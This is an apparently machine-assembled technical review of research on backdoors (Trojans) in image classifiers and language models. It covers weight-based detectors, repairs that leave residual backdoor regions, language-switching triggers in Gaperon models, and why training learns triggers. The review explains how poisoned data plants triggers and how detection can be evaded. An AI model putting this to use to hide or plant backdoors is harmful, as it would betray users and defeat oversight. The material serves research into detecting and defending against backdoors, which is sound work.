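The result also complicates Zheng and colleagues' expectation that small, local triggers would link early neurons to late ones. In the transformers, the triggers that reached the class token earliest were spread over the whole image. *Kill it with FIRE* seems to conflict with this, since it found that simple patterns produced a consistent shift in earlier layers than complicated ones did. Both results can be true, because a trigger may shift the activations of many images in the same way well before its signal reaches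 the class token.

The direction was also used for other diagnostics, such as testing whether adversarial perturbations follow it, but these all required knowing the trigger. Someone who has only the downloaded network would have to recover the trigger first, and searches such as Neural Cleanse sometimes return a pattern that works through different neurons from the real trigger.

### Looking for the route in the weights

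Subtle triggers arrived early in the network, which suggested a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. Whatever an early layer adds to the class token can travel along the skip connections to the end of the network, where the final weights turn it into logits. An early layer in a Trojaned transformer may have learned to use this path to send a signal straight to the target class. If so, the layer's output weights should align unusually well with the target class's final weights.

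For each class $i$, the detector takes the class's final weights $\mathbf{c}_i$ and multiplies them by the output weights $W_l$ of each of the first $n$ layers. It then counts how many of the results exceed a threshold $t$ in size:

$$s_i = \sum_{l=1}^{n} \#\big\{\, j : \big|(\mathbf{c}_i^{\mathsf{T}}W_l)_j\big| > t \,\big\}$$

A class with a high count has many strong potential connections from the early layers. To decide whether the highest count is abnormal, the detector subtracts the second highest from it and divides by the standard deviation of all the counts except the highest. It flags the network if the result is above 3. With five classes and counts of 2, 3, 1, 2 and 20, the gap is 17 and the standard deviation of the other four is about 0.7, which gives a result of about 24. (If the standard deviation is smaller than $t$, the detector divides by $t$ instead, which avoids dividing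 by zero when all the other counts are 0.)

The detector worked well for WaNet and BPP. For WaNet, it identified the correct class over many combinations of $n$ and $t$. SSBA was borderline, with fewer working combinations, and the detector failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. This pattern broadly agrees with the layer-by-layer results, because a trigger whose signal reaches the class token late is less likely to leave a direct connection in the early weights. The detector uses no triggered images, so the agreement gives those results some independent support.

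A defender could run the detector in about a minute per network. The attacks it catches are often the hardest for defences that look for unusual attention patterns in transformers. The defender would still have to choose $n$ and $t$ without knowing which attack to expect. The detector also assumes a single target class. If an attacker planted two Trojans with different targets, both counts could be high, and the gap between them might be too small to flag either. Karayalçin and colleagues add that an attacker who controls training could avoid detection fairly easily.

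## Other inputs that reach the target class after repair, 2026

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (March 2026), Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues repaired networks by removing the trigger direction from their weights. Researchers often test a repair by checking whether the known trigger still works. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues argue that a network can pass this test and still contain the shortcut. On their account, poisoned training creates a region of feature space that leads to the target class, and many changes to an image can reach that region, including the planted trigger. If so, other changes would still produce the target class after the network learned to ignore the trigger.

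### Moving along the trigger direction

Abad and colleagues first checked that the trigger direction leads into the region. They took the penultimate activations of clean images and moved them along the direction in small steps:

$$\varphi_\alpha = \varphi(x) + \alpha\, s\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, $\mathbf{d}$ is the unit-length trigger direction, and $s$ is how far the real trigger moves that image's activations. At $\alpha = 1$, the activations have moved as far as the trigger would move them. The test used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and a ResNet18 with a small-patch Trojan. The target class's average probability was about 7% with no shift, about 90% at 0.6 of the full shift, and nearly 100% at the full shift.

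The result confirms that one average direction describes the trigger's effect well on most images. The smooth, S-shaped rise, which Abad and colleagues also take as evidence that the region is concentrated, follows from the arithmetic of the last layer. Moving in a straight line through the penultimate layer changes every logit at a constant rate, and softmax turns a steady rise in one logit into an S-shaped rise in probability. In the earlier cat example, the trigger adds 8 to the truck logit. Adding 30%, 60% and 100% of that gives truck a probability of about 7%, 45% and 95%. A direction computed from ordinary photographs of trucks would produce the same kind of curve.

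The definition of the region has a similar problem. The paper defines it as

$$R_t = \{\,\mathbf{z} : g(\mathbf{z}) = t\,\}$$

where $g$ is the last layer's calculation and $t$ is the target class. This is every set of activations that the network classifies as the target, including those of the class's own photographs. A clean network has such a region for every class. If the target is "truck", repainting a picture of a cat until it shows a truck would count as finding another trigger. The interesting claim is narrower: that poisoning adds a part of the region which real trucks do not occupy, and that many unfamiliar inputs can reach that part.

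The paper's abstract claims a proof that such inputs exist and are an inevitable result of backdoor training, but the body contains an assumption and an interpretation rather than a theorem. The paper assumes that a trigger is robust, so most small changes to a triggered image leave the prediction at the target class. Other triggers then exist trivially, since a slightly dirty sticker is a different input from a clean one. The paper also interprets the network as compressing each image, here from 3,072 pixel values to 512 activations, so many different pixel changes must produce the same shift in features. This interpretation is reasonable, but clean networks also compress images.

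### What remained after repair

Abad and colleagues looked for other inputs by searching for small changes to each image that would make the network predict the target class and move the image's features along the trigger direction. They did this on CIFAR-10 networks after two kinds of repair, BAN and NAD. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, because disturbed Trojan neurons tend to push predictions towards the target class. NAD trains a clean "teacher" network and retrains the Trojaned one to imitate the teacher's inner layers.

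| Trojan | Planted trigger, after BAN | Found inputs, after BAN | Planted trigger, after NAD | Found inputs, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Trigger that varies by image (Input-Aware) | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Chance is about 10%, so the repairs worked against nearly all the planted triggers. But the found inputs still reached the target class between 63% and 87% of the time.

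These results are more impressive if the images changed only slightly. Brightness values run from 0 to 255, and the study used limits of 8, 16 and 32 on the change to any one value. The paper gives a default limit of 8 and no other limit for the repair tests, but their results look more like those for 32, the limit in its main tests. On the unrepaired Input-Aware network, an ordinary search for the target class succeeded on 22% of images with a limit of 8 and 94% with a limit of 32, so rates of 74% and 85% after repair would be surprising with the smaller limit. If the limit was 32, the found inputs had succeeded 92–100% of the time before repair, and the repairs lowered that rate by 7 to 36 percentage points.

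Abad and colleagues also retrained networks on images with the planted trigger and correct labels and got similar results, although this repair often failed to disable Input-Aware triggers. They then retrained on the altered images their search had found. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 with the patch Trojan, those images still reached the target class 97.7% of the time, and a new search succeeded 97.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that suppressing one set of inputs leaves the rest of the region intact. But each change was fitted to one image, so retraining had no single pattern to suppress. In Neural Cleanse, where one recovered pattern worked on nearly every image, similar retraining usually disabled the planted trigger.

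### The comparison with a clean network

Changes fitted to each image may also force a class in clean networks. Abad and colleagues tested their clean networks only with the planted triggers, which succeeded at about the rate expected by chance. They concluded that the clean networks had no backdoor region, but did not run their search on those networks. Without that control, we cannot tell how much of the 63–87% is due to the poisoning.

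Normally trained networks are easy to fool. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that small perturbations cut the accuracy of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network from 94.01% to 0.01%. This makes the missing control important, but it doesn't settle what the control would have shown, because those perturbations could produce any wrong answer and forcing one chosen class is harder.

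Abad and colleagues argue that their search avoids this difficulty because it rewards movement along the trigger direction, which an arbitrary adversarial example need not follow. But with a limit of 32, a search that ignored this direction did at least as well at reaching the target class in all 12 combinations of dataset and Trojan they tried on ResNet18. The alignment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the search rewarded it and because the direction can include ordinary features of the target class, as it apparently did in some of the vision transformers.

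Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) report a much better control in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. In one experiment, five people with a basic knowledge of machine learning examined classifiers from the TrojAI programme without knowing the triggers, and made small patches that they thought might act as triggers. These patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones, compared with 8% and 3% for randomly chosen patches. Each patch had to work on many images, so it could not rely on the peculiarities of one photograph.

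Sun and colleagues also made their own patches for a separate set of poisoned networks that classified ordinary photographs, and some patches worked better than the planted trigger. In a five-class network, one patch had a success rate of 89.2%, compared with 72.6% for the original trigger. Many of the patches shared the original's colours and may have been rough copies of it, but in a network with a black-and-white trigger, noisy patches that looked nothing like the trigger also outperformed it. The experiment therefore shows that a range of patterns can reach the target class in a poisoned network. These networks had not been repaired, so it cannot show that such a range still works after a repair.

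Other studies have looked for remnants of the backdoor inside repaired networks. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) measured how much of a backdoor remained and found that it persisted even where the trigger rarely worked. The neurons involved in the Trojan still activated in a pattern similar to that before repair, and networks that kept more of the backdoor were easier to attack again. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also warns that a backdoor's features can remain even when the attack success rate is low.

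How easily a backdoor returns seems to depend on the kind of repair. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested repaired versions of LLaVA, an image-and-text model, by training them further on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired by pruning regained a high attack success rate with as few as 50 examples. Models repaired by removing directions from the weights, as Karayalçin and colleagues did in vision transformers, relearned the backdoor much more slowly. Fast relearning is a sign that some of the backdoor remains only if a model that was never poisoned would need more examples, but the difference between the two repairs suggests that pruning left more of it in place.

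### Do ordinary perturbations find the shortcut?

An untargeted adversarial search changes an image so that the network misclassifies it, without specifying which wrong class the network should predict. If a Trojan makes the target class unusually easy to reach, the wrong predictions should be concentrated in that class.

Several studies of convolutional networks found that adversarial examples against a Trojaned network tend to land in the target class. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a study of Trojans that attackers build by editing weights, reported this tendency in the conventionally poisoned CIFAR-10 networks it used for comparison. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) found that more than 40% of adversarial examples landed in the target class. In clean networks the examples were spread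 almost evenly, which would be about 11% for each of the nine wrong classes. Niu and colleagues found the same preference with other Trojans and datasets. Shan (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, had already used a related effect as a defence, planting weaknesses on purpose so that adversarial searches would move towards them and be detected.

By contrast, Abad and colleagues found that the target class was among the least common wrong answers in their CIFAR-10 networks. With the warping Trojan, it received only 1.03% of the images.

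The results for the vision transformers help to explain the conflict, because Karayalçin and colleagues measured both which class the perturbed images ended up in and whether the images had moved along the trigger direction. They measured the direction of movement with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated changes and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives results for networks with 10% poisoning and a perturbation limit of 8. The similarities are averages at layer 8 for the images that reached the target class.

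| Trojan | CIFAR-10, reached target | CIFAR-10, similarity | CIFAR-100, reached target | CIFAR-100, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 19.6% | 0.04 | 7.6% | 0.06 |
| Blended picture | 19.5% | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.06 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 37.6% | 0.23 | 4.0% | 0.70 |
| Faint noise (SSBA) | 15.9% | −0.30 | 0.1% | 0.06 |
| Reduced colour depth (BPP) | 20.5% | 0.58 | 41.5% | 0.83 |
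| Designed patch (TrojanNN) | 17.8% | 0.04 | 0.7% | 0.13 |

On CIFAR-10, every Trojan sent more than an even share of the wrong answers to its target class, consistent with the earlier studies. But for four of the six, the images that reached the target class had hardly moved along the trigger direction or had moved against it. On CIFAR-100, the warping Trojan sent only 4% of the images to its target class, but those images followed the trigger direction closely. The number of wrong answers in the target class is therefore a poor test of whether images used the shortcut to get there.

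Niu and colleagues compared features as well as counts. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the features of adversarial and triggered images, measured just before the last layer, was 0.75 to 0.97. The distance from the same adversarial images to adversarial images made for a clean network was 1.60 to 2.64. But many of the adversarial images shared a predicted class with the triggered ones, and images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar features at that depth. In the study's plot of the features, ordinary images of the target class lie alongside both the adversarial and the triggered images.

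Their retraining results are more persuasive. They retrained Trojaned networks on correctly labeled adversarial examples, then on clean images. In a network that sorts larger photographs into ten classes, this reduced the patch trigger's success from 99.2% to 1.7%, whereas retraining on clean images alone left it at 95.8%. Learning to resist the adversarial examples evidently disabled the trigger too. Both may have reached the target class by the same route, though such training also makes a network less sensitive to small changes in general.

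Mu and colleagues offer a theorem as well. It concerns a linear classifier, which has no inner layers, and a trigger that adds a fixed pattern $P$ to the image. If $r$ is the adversarial perturbation and $r_P$ is the part of it that lies along the trigger pattern, then under certain conditions on the margin

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{c^2\ell^2|P|^4 + \left(\ell|P|^2 + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}\right)^2}}, \qquad c=\sqrt{2}-1$$

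where $\ell$ is the number of poisoned examples, $K$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is the margin on clean training images. The researchers conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger. The bound is weaker than that. However many poisoned examples there are, the right-hand side never exceeds about 0.38, which allows an angle of 67 degrees between the two. A random change to 3,072 pixel values would typically have a ratio below 0.02, so the theorem does guarantee some influence from the trigger, at least in a linear classifier.

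The results were clearer when Karayalçin and colleagues started from triggered images and perturbed them until the network stopped predicting the target class. For every Trojan, the resulting change ran strongly against the trigger direction in the later layers. On CIFAR-100, between about 19% and 48% of the images returned to their true class. Undoing the trigger's effect mostly required reversing the shift it had caused. Part of that shift may be ordinary target-class features, which any move away from the class would also have to reduce.

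### Near in one sense and far in another

Differences between the experiments probably explain some of the disagreement about untargeted searches. Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each Trojan, which may have favoured the target class. The Trojans also differed in strength. The warping trigger worked on 99.5% of images in Niu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network but on only 60.3% in Abad and colleagues'. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because the patch trigger worked on 97.3% of images in Abad and colleagues' study and its target class was still not a common wrong answer.

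Abad and colleagues suggest that the search crosses the nearest boundary and that the backdoor region, though always present, is not near most images. Neural Cleanse detects Trojans because the target class is unusually near, but it measures distance by how much of the image changes, with no limit on how much each pixel changes. The adversarial searches can change every pixel, but only slightly.

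A white patch of 3×3 pixels, the size that Abad and colleagues used, covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 image, so changing a very small area is enough to reach the target class. Suppose a neuron detects the patch by adding up the increase in brightness over those nine pixels, and changes the prediction when the total reaches 900. If the pixels start at 120, turning them white adds 135 to each, or 1,215 in all, which is enough. A perturbation limited to 8 per pixel can add only 72, and even a limit of 32 gives only 288. The perturbation can also change the other 1,015 pixels, but this neuron doesn't respond to them.

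The search has more room to imitate a faint trigger spread over the whole image than a patch. Suppose the faint trigger changes each of the 1,024 pixels by 2, and a neuron adds up the changes that match its pattern and needs a total of 1,500 to activate. The trigger supplies 2,048, and a perturbation limited to 8 per pixel could supply up to 8,192. This fits the high similarities for warping and reduced colour depth on CIFAR-100, and the low ones for patches. But faintness alone is not enough. The SSBA noise drew 2 of 3,200 images to its target class on CIFAR-100 but 2,224 of 3,200 on Tiny-ImageNet, where their similarity to the trigger direction averaged 0.80.

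The same arithmetic applies to the repaired networks. A search limited to slight changes could miss a patch shortcut that still works, so a failed search would not prove that a repair had succeeded. A successful search would not prove that the shortcut remained, either. In the repaired patch networks, the inputs that Abad and colleagues found probably could not activate a patch detector of this kind as strongly as the patch did, so they may have reached the target class through other early neurons, including ones that a clean network would also have.

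## Triggers inside poisoned language models: two studies from 2026

Almost all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which give one answer per image. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities, and uses these to choose the next token. A Trojan can make a language model give a fixed answer, much as it forces an image classifier to predict a certain class, or it can change everything the model writes after the trigger.

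Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, studied mainly the first kind. In August 2026 they reported on Trojans in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models sorted news stories by topic, judged the sentiment of film reviews or responded to requests from a safety dataset. The trigger was a rare token, a phrase or a style of sentence. Half the Trojans came from the usual poisoning with false labels. For the other half, the researchers added the trigger only to examples that already belonged to the target class, so every label was true. (These are usually called dirty-label and clean-label attacks.)

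### Separating the trigger from the poisoned weights

The study measures the target logit minus the source logit, here called $g$. A positive value means that the model prefers the attacker's answer to the right one. Zeng and colleagues measured $g$ in a clean model and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger, and split the total shift into three parts:

$$g_{PT}-g_{CC} = \underbrace{(g_{CT}-g_{CC})}_{\text{trigger}} + \underbrace{(g_{PC}-g_{CC})}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{interaction}}$$

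The first letter gives the model (clean or poisoned) and the second gives the text (clean or triggered). The interaction $I$ is whatever the trigger does in the poisoned model beyond what it does in the clean one, or $(g_{PT}-g_{PC})-(g_{CT}-g_{CC})$. Here are four invented margins:

| Invented values of $g$ | Clean text | Triggered text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | −6 | −5 |
| Poisoned model | −5.5 | 8 |

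The total shift is 8 − (−6) = 14. The trigger alone contributes 1 and the poisoned weights alone contribute 0.5. Their interaction contributes the remaining 14 − 1 − 0.5 = 12.5, or 89% of the total.

The real figures were similar: in Gemma news classifiers with false-label Trojans, the total shift was between 15 and 27, and the interaction made up 87% to 97% of it. But almost any working Trojan would give this result. The trigger has little effect on a clean model, and the poisoned weights can't change the output on clean text much without lowering clean accuracy, so most of the shift has to come from the two together. The interaction would be just as large whether the Trojan used one neuron or every neuron in the model.

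### Which features carry the shift

Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine the interaction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is a feature, and its weight in the sum is the feature's activation.

A feature's contribution to the margin is its activation multiplied by how far its direction favours the target over the source:

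$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\mathsf{T}}(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s)$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction, and $\mathbf{w}_t$ and $\mathbf{w}_s$ are the final weights of the target and source tokens. For each Trojan, the researchers kept about 60 features whose contributions changed most between the clean model on clean text and the poisoned model on triggered text. They then sorted these features into four types by their activations in all four conditions. The table gives one example of each, from an autoencoder with about 131,000 features:

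| Type | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean text | Poisoned model, trigger | Added to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 4.34 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 5.47 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 3.22 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.73 |

The interaction feature behaves much like the trigger neuron in the cat example, since it is nearly inactive until the trigger appears. The suppressed feature normally supports the right answer, and its loss changes the margin more than the interaction feature does. This Trojan therefore works partly by removing evidence for the source class, as *MM-BD* found in image classifiers. The mixed feature was already active on clean text, so it doesn't meet the condition that trigger features stay inactive there.

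Across all models, tasks and triggers, interaction features were the most common type in each of the 27 false-label settings, averaging 47% of the leading features. Mixed features were the most common type in each of the 27 true-label settings, averaging 46%, while interaction features made up 21%. One possible reason is that false-label training repeatedly pairs the trigger with evidence for a class other than the target, whereas true-label training always pairs it with real evidence for the target.

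False-label Trojans thus come closer to a separate shortcut, but more than half of their leading features are still of other types. The evidence also doesn't show the concentration in a few neurons that Sikka and colleagues proposed. The researchers chose to keep 60 features, so that number isn't a measure of how many a Trojan needs.

The percentages also depend on the thresholds the researchers used to separate the types. One of these is an activation floor, which stops tiny activations from counting as large relative changes. At the chosen floor of 0.5, interaction features in Gemma made up 49% of the total for false-label Trojans and 18% for true-label ones. At floors of both 0.25 and 1, they made up about 38% for false-label Trojans and 28% for true-label ones. The difference always had the same sign, but in Gemma it was about three times as large at 0.5 as at 0.25 or 1.

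The attribution formula is also limited because it counts only a feature's direct effect on the logits. If a feature in a middle layer works by activating something in a later layer, its direction may favour neither answer, and its attribution would be close to zero.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the features cause the Trojan behavior by "clamping" them, or replacing their activations with values from a clean model. When the clean model was trained on the same task, attack success fell to at most 15.4% in every setting and clean accuracy hardly changed. This confirms that the replaced features carried the Trojan. It doesn't test the four types, because the researchers instead chose features by how far their activations departed from those on clean text. The more features such a test replaces, the closer it comes to running a clean model in place of the poisoned one.

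The four types were meant to explain why defences work on some Trojans and not others. On Llama, a defence called BEEAR left false-label Trojans with an average success rate of 17% and true-label ones with about 90%, while RepGuard left them with 92% and 31%. These results fit the difference in features, but the comparison is flawed because the study lists the same no-defence success rates for all three models, and some of those rates contradict its own clamping results. For one Llama Trojan, the two figures are 82.4% and 61.2%.

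### A trigger that changes the language

These tasks are mostly choices between two answers, so one margin can describe the attack. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a Trojan that changes what a model writes. They used Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose makers planted harmless triggers during the original training. In the 8-billion-weight version, a trigger of three Latin-sounding words (nine tokens) makes the model continue an English text in French. It worked 98.9% of the time.

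French is not a class with its own logit, so Kulumba and colleagues averaged the logits of a set of French tokens and subtracted the average for a set of English ones. The median difference was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. This measures only the next token, whereas the switch to French has to last for a whole passage. But once the model has written a few French words, they make further French more likely, so the trigger may only need to change those first few words.

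To trace the signal, the researchers saved the activations from a run with the trigger. They then replaced the trigger tokens with random noise, which returned the model to English, and copied saved activations back in one place at a time. If $D$ is the French-English difference, each place's contribution is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{triggered}}-D_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

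The difference is typically 5.5 in the triggered run and −0.9 in the corrupted one, so a component that brings it back to 2.3 has a recovery of 3.2/6.4, or 50%.

The signal formed mainly in layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32, numbered from 0. In these layers, attention moved information from the nine trigger tokens into the last one, from which the model predicts the next word. Many attention heads (units that each move information between tokens) contributed, but none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. Reordering the three trigger words made little difference unless their order was completely reversed, which cut the success rate to 69.8%. Scrambling all nine tokens was much more damaging, and the model then favoured French on only 12% of prompts.

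In the later layers, the last layer's MLP, which processes each token separately, had the highest recovery, at about 62%. Attention in layer 17 was next at 22%, but its recovery varied widely between prompts, and the researchers could not establish what this attention did.

### The signal in the middle layers

Between those two stages, the signal was hard to detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell French from English using the model's activations on ordinary sentences. In layers 17 to 26, the probes classified the triggered text as English even though the model was about to write French. The researchers conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the ordinary French-English direction, so the signal can change without moving the activations along that direction.

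Their own check undermines the geometric part of this claim. They computed the French-English direction by averaging the differences between 30 pairs of translated sentences, but the pairs agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29 have no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes may also have learned to recognise the language the model was reading, which was still English. The signal evidently doesn't look like ordinary French text in these layers, but the subspace that carries it is still unknown.

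Two interventions blocked the switch. Preventing attention to the trigger tokens worked when it began at the first layer but had no effect when confined to the late layers, by which time the information had already moved. Replacing all the activations at the last trigger token in a single layer also worked, whichever of the tested layers was used, and Kulumba and colleagues call that token a "serial bottleneck".

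A bottleneck at the last token is almost inevitable in the late layers, because the model computes the next word from that token alone. The middle layers are more informative, because later attention could in principle have read the trigger again from the other eight tokens, but it did not restore the switch. Replacing everything at the last token is a crude repair, however, since it also removes what the model needs to continue the text, and the output was sometimes nonsense.

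Random noise can damage a model in other ways too, so the researchers repeated their main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. They again found the bottleneck and the same role for the last MLP. But restoring the last token at layer 3 now gave 47% recovery, compared with 1% under noise, so a large part of the signal may form earlier than the first test suggested.

### Separate from ordinary language, or part of it?

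Ordinary French may pass through the same components as the trigger, so a bottleneck need not be a separate route. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads most important to the trigger with the ten most important to ordinary text in the same language. In Gaperon models of three sizes, the two lists shared roughly three to six heads, where chance would give almost none. The trigger seems to reuse components that the model already uses to choose a language. The evidence is stronger for a second trigger, which switches the output to German, because disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models.

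Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, searched the same models with sparse autoencoders and found that a feature can detect the trigger without controlling the switch. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, some features of the attention and MLP outputs identified triggered text perfectly, but removing them changed almost nothing. Removing a few features of the layer's full activations, which include everything that earlier layers have added, cut the French trigger's success from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the continuations were then in English. The most effective single feature accounted for most of that drop.

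The trigger seems to act through a small, separable route, at least in that layer. Adding one feature to ordinary English prompts also produced French 89% of the time, though none of the features tested from the same autoencoder produced German. A feature from another autoencoder for that layer, trained on text without the triggers, produced German 93% of the time. That feature may control the output language in general without being part of the trigger's route. The route also isn't wholly specific to one Trojan, because a single feature of the first autoencoder was the best detector of both triggers.

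It is uncertain how far these features are the model's own units. The best results came from autoencoders trained on text with extra triggers, which the researchers had added to up to about 1% of the examples. When the autoencoders were trained on ordinary text, removing features in that layer lowered the French trigger's success rate by at most 38 percentage points. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders with partly random, frozen components scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, including a test of editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The removal experiments still show that removing a few directions can block the switch, whether or not each direction is one of the model's own units.

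Other Trojans that change generated text also depend on removable directions, like the trigger direction Karayalçin and colleagues found in vision transformers. Kim and colleagues removed one direction per layer from layers 12 to 34 of chatbots that answered triggered requests with an insult, a stock refusal or code containing a secret key. Average attack success fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in one model and from 99.1% to 5.0% in another. But the directions overlapped with those the chatbots use to refuse harmful requests. In one chatbot that responded to the trigger with insults, removing them raised the rate of harmful answers by 6 percentage points when the method protected refusal and by 14 when it didn't.

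Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest separation between a Trojan and the model's normal abilities. In *SafeSeek*, they found that disabling 0.42% of a model's units cut attack success from 100% to 0.4% while preserving over 99% of the model's general performance. However, their search specifically favoured a small set of units that produces the Trojan's behaviour and whose removal leaves the model working normally. The result shows that such a set exists, but the search could have found it even if the Trojan also used many units the model needs for ordinary text.

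The disagreement may be partly due to when the Trojans were added. Yu, Kim, Zeng and their colleagues added Trojans to finished models by further training, whereas Gaperon learned its triggers during its original training, at the same time as it learned French. A Trojan added later may stay more separate from what the model learned earlier. The studies also used different triggers, tasks and methods, so a fair test would have to plant the same trigger in the same model at both stages.

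## Why training builds the shortcut: the decoy-branch experiment, 2026

Training only adjusts weights to lower the loss, whether an attacker adds a Trojan to a finished model or plants it from the start. The trigger is one repeated pattern that predicts the label of every poisoned sample, so networks learn it as an unusually easy way to lower the loss.

Suppose a ten-class network starts by giving every class a probability of 10%. For each image labelled "truck", training raises the weights from active neurons to the truck logit in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and for each image with another label, it lowers them in proportion to 0.1. Take a neuron that responds only to the trigger, with an activation of 1 on 100 poisoned images, all labelled "truck", and 0 on everything else. Its weight rises in proportion to 100 × 0.9 = 90. A neuron that responds to wheels might have an activation of 1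 on 50 trucks and 50 cars. Its weight rises in proportion to 50 × 0.9 − 50 × 0.1 = 40, so the trigger neuron's weight grows more than twice as fast.

When the labels are false, few features other than the trigger predict them. A poisoned photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but the network also trains on clean images, from which it learns to associate whiskers with "cat". Without the trigger, it could fit the false labels only by memorising the poisoned images one at a time.

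When a poisoned image keeps its true label, the network can learn to classify it by natural features, such as a truck's wheels, instead of the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found that such an attack works if the images are hard to classify by their natural features. Throughout training, the loss on these poisoned images was similar to the loss on clean ones, and often much lower. The loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high, so the network had learned to depend on the trigger even though every label was correct.

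### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Researchers first proposed it to explain why networks that could memorise their training data still do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the idea precise and showed that the bias can also do harm. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate two classes. One cut is enough if one class has low values and the other has high values, while classes that alternate in five bands need four.

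In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. A network could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone, but networks trained on the combined images used only the digits. Shuffling the photographs between images had no effect on their predictions, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. In another experiment, on artificial data, networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored more complex ones that were always right. They learned the complex features perfectly once the researchers removed the simple one.

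Unlike these simple features, a trigger appears in only a small share of the training images, so the network still has to learn what cats and trucks look like to classify the rest. Simplicity bias suggests that a network will learn an easy trigger readily, but not that it will ignore everything else. It is also hard to say how simple a given trigger is. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

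### How quickly networks learn the trigger

If triggers are easy to learn, the loss on poisoned samples should fall before the loss on clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks, and the loss on poisoned samples fell first every time. For six of the attacks, the average loss on those samples was almost zero after two epochs, or passes through the training data. The other three were learned more slowly and were also the least successful, although two of them still worked on more than 99% of images. Li and colleagues argue that a trigger has to be easy to learn, because otherwise the attack would be weak or would need many more poisoned samples.

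Clean and poisoned samples overlap a lot, which the average doesn't show. After 20 epochs of ordinary training with a small-patch Trojan, Li and colleagues selected the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss. Only 26% of these were poisoned, compared with 10% in a random selection. By then, the network had learned many clean images just as well.

Later studies found exceptions to the rule. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which supplied the Trojaned models that Karayalçin and colleagues used, reports that networks learn poisoned samples faster in most cases, especially when there are many of them or the trigger is strong. The small patch was an exception. The researchers suspect it is too small to survive the random alterations that training programs often make to images. This would explain why Li and colleagues, who made no such alterations, saw the network learn the patch almost at once.

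*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui et al., 2024) found that networks learn some triggers faster than clean images and others more slowly. Random noise blended faintly into the image was much harder to learn than ordinary images when few samples were poisoned, but easier when many were. With 1% of the images poisoned, that trigger still ended up working 99.99% of the time. Learning speed therefore indicates how easy a trigger is to learn under particular conditions, and a network can learn a trigger slowly and still respond to it very strongly.

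### Offering the network a simple route

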